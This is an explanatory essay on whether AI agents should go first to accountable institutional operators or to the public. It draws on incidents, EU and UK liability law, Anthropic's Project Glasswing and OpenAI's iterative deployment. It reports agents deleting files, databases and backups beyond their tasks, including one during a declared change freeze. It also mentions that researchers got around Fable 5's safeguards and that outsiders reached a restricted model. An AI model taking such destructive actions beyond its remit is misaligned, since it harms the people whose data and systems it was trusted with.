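# Institutional early adopters and safety norms for autonomous AI agents

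## What an accountable operator is, and who runs automated systems today

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* contrasts agents, which search files and write code on someone's behalf, with ordinary chatbots, which converse. Companies and private individuals both use agents now, and people who study AI governance disagree about whether the two groups should adopt them at the same time. On one view, autonomous systems should go first to organisations that outsiders can identify, inspect and stop, and then to the general public once those organisations have worked out how to run them safely. Truck fleets, robotaxi companies and banks all have some experience relevant to this idea.

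Suppose an agent told to tidy a folder deletes a file it should have kept, once on a bank's server and once on a private person's laptop. At the bank, an employee who needs the file will report it missing, and an administrator can cut off the agent's access. The bank bears the loss. If the law required the bank to keep the file as a business record, a regulator may investigate and publish its findings, so other banks hear of the mistake. On the laptop, the owner has to notice that the file is missing, and may not open the folder for months. The owner can close the program, if anyone is watching it. The owner also bears the loss, unless a claim against the company that made the agent succeeds, and nobody else hears of the mistake unless the owner tells them.

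Real cases on private computers are similar. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Davidov alleged that it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos, which Apple's support staff helped to recover from iCloud. The law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he later recovered through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026. In both cases the files were recovered from a storage service unconnected to the agent, and the public knows about the loss only because the owner posted about it. Another user, who said that Google's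 Antigravity agent had wiped a laptop in July 2026, posted a report titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, with a severity grade and an incident summary, much as a company's engineers would.

### Developers, operators and users

The developer is the company that builds the automated system or the AI model. The operator is the organisation that runs the system in daily use and decides where and how it acts. The user is the person who gives the system tasks or rides in it. When a bank buys an agent from an AI company, the AI company is the developer, the bank is the operator and the clerk who works with the agent is the user. Consumer deployment means releasing a system directly to individuals, who use it on their own account, so there is no operator to supervise them.

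The EU's AI Act draws the same distinction in different terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* calls the operator a "deployer" and excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. (The Act uses "operator" for a wider group that includes developers, importers and distributors.) The law firm Freshfields points out that deployers must monitor the high-risk systems they run. A private user has no such duty, and the Act does not assign the deployer's role to anyone else, so the only monitoring left is whatever the developer does after the sale.

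An operator might also contribute oversight, safety norms and safety learning. Oversight is the ability of people inside or outside an organisation to see what a system does and to correct or stop it. A safety norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. Keeping backups where an agent cannot reach them would be an example. Safety learning means noticing a failure, finding its cause, correcting it and telling others who face the same risk.

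That chain breaks easily, even among companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database, including data on more than 1,200 executives, during a declared freeze on changes. Nine months later Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that handles bookings for car rental firms, with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. PC Gamer noted that it ended well, thanks to Railway. In October 2026 an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes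 TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Evidently, other firms still gave agents the power to delete critical data after the earlier losses were reported.

Comparing how companies and private people fare requires a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by exposure, meaning the amount of use, such as miles driven or tasks done. Press reports of disasters don't count the tasks that went well, so such stories can't show which group fares better.

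### Four tests, and how a large firm can fail them

An accountable operator is one that outsiders can identify, that keeps records, that can pay for harm, and that an authority can order to stop. Not every big company meets this description.

In June 2019, well before banks had AI agents, staff at JPMorgan's broker-dealer permanently deleted about 47 million emails while fixing a faulty project for clearing out old messages. They ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018 because the firm's archiving vendor had led them to believe that the archive would protect anything the law required the firm to keep. The vendor had not applied the retention settings to one email domain. NBC Chicago reported that nobody noticed until October, when a team collecting documents for legal cases found a gap, and that the firm told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the following January. At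 least twelve investigations had demanded messages that the firm could no longer produce. Eight of these were the SEC's own, and the firm warned only one of those eight teams. The SEC's order called the effect on the investigations "unknown – and unknowable". NYU Law records that the order is dated 22 June 2023 and carries a $4 million penalty. It was the third time the firm had accepted punishment for failing to preserve electronic records.

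This is a bad performance by one of the best-resourced institutions in the world, but it is still better than the laptop case in one respect. Although it took four years, a team whose job included looking for old documents found the gap, a regulator examined it, and anyone can now read how it happened.

Identity can be a hard test even for a large, well-known firm, because a particular agent inside it may have no owner that anyone can find. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents and a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The specialists described employees with no technical training creating thousands of agents, and nearly all ten wanted a basic register of which agents exist and who owns them. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company, and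 they report practitioners' fears without counting unowned agents. I would not estimate the size of the problem from this, but the demand for a register suggests that many firms lack one.

Whether an operator pays for a loss depends on who has a claim against it as well as on how much money it has. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause, so a rich firm can owe nothing for a loss. A new EU product liability directive will soon change part of this. It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, according to the text that Lexaris reproduces, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, the date given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The European Parliament's *Liability for defective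 products* says that individuals will be able to claim for the destruction of data that they do not use professionally, provided that the product was defective. Under such a rule, the loss of Davidov's photos might support a claim, but the loss of Baude's lecture notes probably would not, and PocketOS would have no claim because it is a company. The EU has meanwhile withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) finds that who should answer for agents' harm is still in dispute.

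An order to stop is useful only if the firm can carry it out, and a firm can't be sure it has switched off all its agents unless it can list them. One specialist interviewed by Elsayed and Jones asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" because they were worried about agents that call on other companies' agents.

Britain has come close to writing the four tests into law for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires an "authorised self-driving entity" to take responsibility for each vehicle's continuing ability to drive itself safely and legally. It also lets ministers license a separate operator, who must detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. Both must have good repute and good financial standing. A public register names the self-driving entity, and ministers can suspend a vehicle's authorisation while they investigate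 a suspected breach. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and in late 2025 the government was still collecting evidence on operator licensing through *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

### Five arrangements

Telematics devices record a vehicle's location, speed, braking or video and send the data to its operator. An electronic logging device (ELD) is wired to a truck's engine and records the driver's working hours. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. In driverless operation, automation does all the driving and the vehicle has no human driver. The table shows the usual position in each arrangement, but contracts, insurers and courts can move the cost elsewhere.

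| Arrangement | Who builds it | Who runs it | Who sees the logs | Who usually pays first | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrier with bought telematics | Telematics vendor | Carrier | Carrier and vendor; inspectors see ELD records | Carrier and its insurer | Carrier; road safety regulator |
| Robotaxi company with its own software | Robotaxi company, often on a carmaker's vehicle | The same company | The same company; regulators see what it must report | The same company and its insurer | The same company; the authority that grants its permit |
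| Private driver with driver assistance | Carmaker and its suppliers | Driver | Carmaker, if the car transmits data; the driver sees little | Driver and the driver's insurer | Driver, for one car; carmaker or regulator, for a whole model |
| Company with a bought AI agent | Model developer, often with a separate agent vendor | Company | Company, if it keeps them; vendors see part | Company | Company, by removing access; vendors, by ending service |
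| Consumer with a personal agent | Developer | Consumer | Developer; the consumer sees a history of the task | Consumer | Consumer, for one account; developer, for everyone |

In the trucking row, unlike the others, the automated system watches a human driver and does not drive. Trucking can therefore show whether an organisation makes good use of recorded data, but it offers little evidence on whether a machine acting alone is safe. The consumer row describes products already on sale, where the developer can usually see more of what the agent does, and stop more of it, than the person nominally running it.

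A robotaxi company is usually both developer and operator. Truslow and Higgins, of the Eno Center for Transportation, describe companies that spend heavily to own their fleets, map the streets and provide remote assistance, while driverless cars are not yet on sale to private households. (The ride-hailing company Lyft funded their work.) Because such a company controls the logs, the software and the fleet, it can trace the fault when a car makes a mistake, rewrite the code and keep the cars parked in the meantime, subject to its operating permits.

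PocketOS was in a much weaker position. Its agent came from one company, the agent's model from a second, and its data storage from a third. A buyer-operator can narrow an agent's permissions or stop using it, but it cannot repair the model and may not be able to establish why the model did what it did. JPMorgan had the same problem with its archive, where staff relied on a vendor's description of settings they had not checked. Robotaxi records are therefore weak evidence about companies that buy agents, at least where safety depends on changing the software. A buyer does have more freedom to complain, whereas a company might soften criticism of its own product. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, publicly blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe.

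### Early and late adopters

The idea that some people adopt a technology before others and influence those who follow owes much to the American sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, Rogers plotted people by when they adopted an innovation and divided the resulting bell curve by standard deviations from the average. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, the next 34 per cent the late majority, and the last 16 per cent laggards. In the looser sense that matters for AI agents, an institutional early adopter is an organisation that uses a technology before most others do, such as a truck carrier, robotaxi company or bank.

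Rogers found that early adopters tend to have more money, more education and larger operations than later adopters. If early adopters have few accidents, the reason may be that they were careful and well funded to begin with. This selection effect can make a practice look better than it is. Most safety norms are preventive, and Rogers also observed that preventive innovations spread slowly because their reward is a bad event that never happens.

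Institutions have often adopted a technology before the public without anyone planning it. Truslow and Higgins give the example of satellite navigation. In the 1960s it cost so much that only governments and industry bought it, and the public took it up after prices fell in the late 1990s. AI agents have had no such interval between institutional and public use. Davidov's family and PocketOS lost their files within three months of each other, to agents running on the same developer's models. Institutions will adopt the next generation of agents before the public only if somebody decides that they should.

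Whether that would be a good decision depends on three questions, on which the competing views differ. Does a system cause less harm when an organisation supervises it than when a private individual runs it? Do people outside the organisation learn of failures, or does it fix them quietly and keep the lessons to itself? And do early adopters' practices suit later adopters? A bank can assign staff to review what its agents are allowed to access, but a person with one laptop and no IT department needs some other protection, and the bank's experience may not show what that is.

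## The case for deploying through accountable operators first

The case for letting accountable operators deploy agents first rests on five claims about them. They keep their records in one place, they employ people who can act on those records, and they can pay for the harm they cause. They are also few enough to inspect and can stop using a faulty system at once.

The best-known attempt to put this view into practice is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a new model to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and withheld it from everyone else. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it wanted the project to "spur institutions toward operating norms" fit for a world of cheap AI models that can hack. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the project a "differential access program". Britain's Automated Vehicles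 Act applies a similar idea to cars through licensed operators. Anthropic was mainly worried about criminals, but the general case for starting with accountable operators also covers accidents.

### Noticing failures and correcting them

Suppose each task an agent performs has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one failure in n tasks is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, which reaches 95 per cent when n is about 30,000. An operator that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day, logs them all and recognises failures when they happen will probably see one within a month. If scattered individuals use the same agent and report, for illustration, 2 per cent of the failures they suffer, a report arrives once in 500,000 tasks on average, and it takes about 1.5 million tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one report.

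A popular consumer agent might handle 1.5 million tasks in a day, so the public could well report a failure before a bank would. But more people would be harmed, because 1.5 million tasks contain 150 failures on average, compared with three in the bank's 30,000.

All this assumes that the operator notices its failures. JPMorgan took about four months to notice its missing emails, and an operator that catches only one failure in 50 needs 1.5 million tasks, just as the public does. Smaller operators also need to share the failures they find. If ten of them run 3,000 tasks each, each has a 26 per cent chance of seeing the failure and there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will, but the others benefit only if they hear about it. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind when it launched Glasswing, since it expected partners to "share information and best practices with each other" as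 far as they could.

Developers of consumer agents have logs too, and Anthropic or Google can collect records from far more sessions than any bank can, whether or not anyone complains. However, a log of what the agent did may not show whether the outcome was harmful. The command that deletes a folder of temporary files looks much like the command that deletes a folder of family photos, and the computer reports both as successful. Davidov knew the difference because he knew what the family kept on that computer. At a bank, the people who know what a file was for work in the same organisation as the people who hold the log.

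This reply has limits. Someone who finds the photos gone may well tell the agent, perhaps in the same conversation, and a developer could search its logs for such messages. That search would still miss a loss the owner discovers months later. Logs are more useful against deliberate misuse, because the request itself can reveal the user's intent, and Anthropic wants them for this purpose even from organisations. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that organisations in Anthropic's current cybersecurity programme must let it retain their data to watch for misuse, though Anthropic was planning an option without retention.

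Once someone notices a failure, someone has to correct it. A bank pays administrators to restore lost files and press the vendor for an explanation, while a private user can stop using the product, or change a setting if they can find it. Many small companies are more like the private user.

### Paying for harm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell explained why the ability to pay matters. A person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court would order. Since a court can take only what they have, they have reason to treat a very large harm as if it were a smaller one.

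Suppose a precaution costs $400 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss to somebody else by one percentage point. It is worth taking because it prevents $1,000 of harm on average. A company with ample assets will take it, because it reduces the company's expected liability by the same $1,000. A person with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves them only $200 on average, and they have no financial reason to take it. More generally, let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and w the wealth of the person who may cause it. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. If w is less than h, the person faces a cost of only x + p(x)w and will usually spend too little on care. Shavell added that such people engage too much in risky activities. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, because it would mostly cover harm they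 would never have had to pay for.

This is a good argument for solvent operators, but not every organisation is solvent. A start-up with little money can be no more able to pay damages than an individual, and the damages from a bad enough failure would exceed anyone's assets. Legislators can require minimum assets or insurance, and Britain's requirement that self-driving companies be of good financial standing is a step in that direction.

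The argument also applies only to harm to other people. Davidov and Baude bore their own losses, so they already had a strong reason to avoid them. They did not know that the agent would delete what it did, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have changed that. The judgment-proof problem arises for consumers when, for example, a personal agent breaks into someone else's account or spends someone else's money.

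A firm whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, so insurers try to restore the incentive. Before it offers cover, a commercial insurer may ask how the firm backs up its data, who can change critical systems and what losses it has had. It may send an engineer to inspect the premises, refuse to cover certain uses, or leave the firm to pay the first part of every loss. It can also raise the premium after a bad year.

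The more claims a firm has had, the more its own record affects its premium. Actuaries weigh the firm's losses against the average for similar firms. One traditional formula gives the firm's own record a weight equal to the square root of n/1,082, where n is its number of claims, up to a maximum of 1. A fleet with 300 claims gets a weight of 53 per cent, and a person with one claim gets 3 per cent. A large operator that becomes safer should therefore see its premium fall, while a careful individual pays almost the same as a careless one. (Insurers can also spread common standards by asking every client for the same precautions.) A new kind of agent has no claims history, so its first insurers would have to guess at the risk.

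### Inspecting operators and withdrawing a system

A small team of inspectors can visit 50 companies in a year and compare what they find, but no team could visit a million homes, and few people would want inspectors in theirs. With few operators, an authority can also make permission depend on their conduct, as some regulators do by granting robotaxi permits in stages. If a deployment goes wrong, the authority knows whom to call, and the operator can remove the agent from every machine it controls.

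Most consumer agents depend on a model in the developer's own data centres, so the developer can stop them by switching the model off for everybody. Operators have a clearer advantage when the model runs on equipment that the developer cannot reach. Once a developer has let the public download a model, it cannot take back the copies.

### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic wrote in its launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this work. The flaws Mythos Preview had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

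Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in important systems before attackers had a comparable tool. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

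For nine weeks, only organisations could use the model. On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more would get access once they met its security requirements. It said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet developed. By 9 June Anthropic was satisfied with its safeguards and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5's safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no such handover, and that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

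Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government was responding to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It withdrew the public model as fast as the restricted one, which weakens the claim that only deployment through operators allows a quick withdrawal. Identifiable users did have some advantage afterwards, because the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, while the public waited until 1 July for Fable 5.

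Anthropic maintains that the weakness was minor and that less capable public models could find the same software flaws. If so, the government took a useful product away from everyone for over two weeks because of a small fault, which illustrates the risk that an authority able to stop deployments immediately may stop one by mistake.

Glasswing's partners were few enough to inspect at first, but Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. Inspecting the partners would not have been enough anyway. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that outsiders gained access to the restricted model in April with help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

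In October Anthropic replaced the division between partners and the public with three tiers of access for people who work in security. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, while the higher ones are for organisations, according to Anthropic's support page. Todd reports a test of multi-stage cyberattacks in which the lowest tier's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts and the middle tier's blocked none. Organisations can therefore still get more access than individuals, but an individual who undergoes a check can now get more than the general public.

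### What the restricted period taught

In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical in severity). The main lesson was that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

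Over three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes much of the difference from open-source projects to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This supports the claim that operators have staff who can act. The comparison is loose, though, because Anthropic does not give the severity of the 2,100 flaws or the number that customers left unpatched, and many of the open-source reports were only weeks old. Opus 4.7 was also publicly available, so the result does not support restricting access.

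Even rich companies found it hard to fix flaws fast enough. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) described Microsoft as struggling to do so, and reported that dozens of its engineers and managers met in mid-May to discuss Glasswing. Mozilla seems to have coped better. Anthropic credits it with finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

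By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every finding for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck's total also includes many findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. The 12 per cent is therefore the fairer measure of how maintainers responded, though it is still low.

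Outsiders can't calculate the same percentage for the partners. As Cornelißen points out, a company such as Microsoft or Cisco may find and patch flaws in its own software without those fixes appearing in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic surveyed some of its partners, who reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many they had patched, according to Todd. The public knows more about how volunteers responded than about how some of the world's largest companies did, which is a problem for an argument that relies on operators being easy to inspect.

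In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" and suspected that something was wrong with the data. Anthropic has a respectable reason for withholding details, because publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch helps attackers. The industry's convention is to wait 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But the convention still allows a company to publish the number of flaws it has fixed.

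It is also unclear how much of the discovery was due to the restricted model. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found no comparable tests of how well a model discovers flaws, so it looked at how many serious ones 21 notable organisations had made public. The number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and by 262 per cent in May. It went on rising, and Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 in June, some 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. (CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.)

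Anthropic gave its partners a better model and a great deal of free computing at the same time, so Epoch AI could not tell how many of these flaws an older model would have found on the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic could have separated the effect of the model from that of the computing by giving some partners the same free computing with an older model. A restricted release to 50 known organisations was an unusually good opportunity for such a trial.

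So far these lessons concern flaws in software. Supporters of the operator-first view also expect early operators to learn how to run an agent safely and to pass on what they learn. Glasswing produced methods for finding and sorting flaws that others could use. Anthropic offered qualifying customers the instructions and tools that it and its partners had developed, and Cisco published the specification of its own system. But these methods would not help someone whose agent deletes the wrong folder.

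The safeguards that allowed Fable 5's general release seem to have come mostly from outside Glasswing. In April, Anthropic planned to refine them on a less dangerous model, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. The Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview for security work, which is much of what the public safeguards block, so their experience probably revealed little about how those safeguards would perform. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, although Amazon's cloud business had been a Glasswing partner from the start. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that Glasswing had taught it "a great deal" about responding to dangerous capabilities, but gave few details.

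The general release also came four weeks before the promised 90 days were up. When the public received a model of the same class, outsiders had seen only interim results, and the usual waiting period had not ended for many flaws. The restriction gave the partners a head start on attackers, which might have been useful even if nobody had learned anything. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. This may be because the patches came in time or because attackers had little use for the flaws. The value of the head start depends on how many serious flaws the partners had closed by 9 June, but most of the partners that Anthropic surveyed have not disclosed how many they patched.

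## The cases for wider release and for making the developer answerable

OpenAI has long defended a different order of deployment from Project Glasswing's. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release each AI system to the public, learn from how people use it, and use those lessons to make the next system safer. A third view, common among people who write about self-driving cars, is that who uses a system first matters less than whether the company that controls the software has to pay when it fails.

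### How OpenAI came to favour wide release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. It published successively larger versions and released the full model that November. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to the company's earlier belief that AI would become powerful in one sudden leap. A developer that expects a leap can only rehearse for it, by treating today's weak systems as if they were much stronger. OpenAI now expects steady progress, with each system somewhat more capable than the one before. On that assumption, people can prepare for the next system by using the present one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

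Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage has a point about the history, since publishing a model in stages and watching what happens is already a form of iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), has since called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to its strategy. The burden of proof matters more for agents, because a developer that waits for proof of danger before restricting an agent may get it only after customers have suffered losses.

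Altman also makes a political case. He expects that either a handful of companies or people in general will control the most powerful AI, and he wants the latter. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person). That would put the most capable agents in consumers' hands.

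### What a varied public finds

Banks use their agents for banking work, so those agents are unlikely to encounter a photo library shared by two phones or a lecturer's only copy of a syllabus. A fault that appears only in such situations can go unnoticed through years of careful use at a bank.

Suppose an agent has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100,000 tasks in public use. Only 40 of them can arise in a bank's work, at the same rate. A bank that recognises all its failures will find almost all 40 within a million tasks, but it will never find the other 60. If members of the public report 2 per cent of their failures, their reports will reveal only about 18 of the faults after a million tasks, but about 95 after 15 million. Those 15 million tasks will also include about 15,000 failures.

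The choice therefore depends on how much the faults in private use overlap with those in office use. The known cases suggest a good deal of overlap. Davidov, Baude, Replit's customer and PocketOS all lost data because an agent could delete more than its task required, and a bank might well have found that problem for everyone else. But the press reported these cases, and it may never hear of stranger failures in people's homes.

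The launch of Fable 5 offers some support for wide release, since Amazon researchers found the weakness in its safeguards within three days. But they needed only access to the public version's safeguards, which Anthropic could have given a few skilled teams before the launch, without millions of other people using the model.

Supporters of wide release also expect the public to adapt. Altman says that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". Someone who has seen a weak agent misplace a file may start keeping backups before stronger agents arrive. A restricted release postpones that lesson. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

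The comparison is less reassuring than they intend. The United States passed its main vehicle safety law in 1966, 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T, and many people died on the roads in between. A driving licence also restricts who may drive, which is close to what the operator-first view proposes. Adaptation to AI agents has been patchy so far, and the publicity about Replit did not prevent what happened at PocketOS.

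The public may at least be more candid than companies. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, describe a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then moved off again with her pinned underneath. Cruise told regulators and the public about the first collisions but not the dragging. Similarly, JPMorgan told only one of eight SEC teams about its missing emails. Companies like these have permits, lawsuits and share prices to think about, while Davidov and Baude had little to lose by telling everyone what had happened.

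This argument works only for failures that users can see. Wide release lets more people see those failures, but most of the records from a consumer agent go to its developer rather than its users, and the developer has the same reasons as Cruise to keep quiet about them.

### Unequal access

Restricting a valuable tool to a few organisations gives them an advantage. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* points out that a model like Mythos threatens the defences of individual users as well as those of critical infrastructure. Yet at first only the companies that Anthropic chose could use it to repair their own systems. JPMorgan had access that a small competing bank probably lacked. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, objects that Anthropic made itself the arbiter of who could have a strategically important technology.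 This objection applies even if Anthropic chose well, because nobody had authorised it to make that decision.

A government could take over restricting access to new models, for its own reasons. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes US officials as tempted to turn Anthropic's voluntary restriction into a general rule. One possible reason is that intelligence agencies would like to learn which software flaws a new model can find, and perhaps exploit them, before they are patched.

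Nine weeks is not long for one model, but if the same companies go first with every new generation, they will always have the better tools. In some markets, an early lead is hard to reverse. Walker Smith and Wansley expect robotaxis to be such a market, because a larger fleet spreads its development costs over more rides and drives fewer empty miles between them. They also think having only one company would be less safe, because independent developers try different designs, and if a cyberattack disables one fleet, another can carry its passengers.

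OpenAI chose a different compromise for its own cybersecurity model. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with looser restrictions, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Applicants had to pass an identity check, and OpenAI would monitor how they used the model. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with trust and safeguards. An action plan OpenAI published the same month predicts that advanced hacking ability will soon spread beyond a few actors, in which case restricting it would only delay its spread.

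Anthropic's three tiers from October look much like this, so the two companies now disagree less than their statements suggest. Both admit individuals whom they can identify, monitor and cut off. These individuals pass three of the four tests for an accountable operator, at least in the developer's view. Most would fail the remaining test because they could not pay for a large harm.

### Irreversible harm and limited permissions

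The main objection to wide release is that some harm cannot be undone. Let N be the number of tasks an agent performs, p the chance that a task fails, r the share of failures that are irreversible, and L the average loss from an irreversible failure. The expected irreversible loss is N × p × r × L. With 10 million tasks a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent fails 1,000 times a day. If a quarter of those failures each permanently destroy something worth $2,000, the loss is $500,000 a day until someone fixes the fault.

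Operator-first deployment reduces N. A developer can instead release an agent widely but limit what it may do, which reduces r and L. Suppose the agent can only move files to a bin from which the owner can restore them, so that r falls from 25 per cent to 1 per cent. The daily loss then drops to $20,000. The developer would have to cut use from 10 million tasks a day to 400,000 to achieve the same result by restricting access.

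Some limits also let people learn more from an agent's mistakes than others do. If an agent must move files to the bin instead of deleting them permanently, its owner can still notice and report that it removed the wrong folder. Barring the agent from files altogether avoids such mistakes, but then nobody learns how to prevent them. A spending cap falls in between, since it allows small mistakes with money, but people learn little from them about how the agent would handle a house purchase.

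Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a secret or showing someone the instructions for a weapon. Limits can also fail, as some of Fable 5's safeguards did. If the public can download a model, a malicious user can retrain it to remove the limits, a danger that OpenAI acknowledges.

OpenAI allows for exceptions to wide release. In its 2025 statement, the company says that if a model's risks come to outweigh its benefits, it may confine the model to controlled settings or trusted users. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, a significant concession because its strategy is to learn from earlier models. Altman can imagine periods of trading "some empowerment for more resilience". The disagreement with the operator-first view is therefore largely about how dangerous an agent must be before its developer restricts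 it, and who decides.

### The same driver in every car

Neither side of that debate says much about who pays when an agent causes harm. Writers on self-driving cars have considered this question for longer.

Walker Smith and Wansley observe that all the cars in a robotaxi company's fleet run the same automated driving system, so "every robotaxi deployed by one company has the same driver". The developer of that system is, in effect, the driver. A software fault in one car is a fault in all of them, and the passengers can do nothing about it. Under the Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act of 2019, a model law they cite, a qualified company would declare to the state that it was the legal driver of certain vehicles. The company might be the software's developer, a carmaker, a fleet operator or even an insurer, but the state would know whom to hold responsible.

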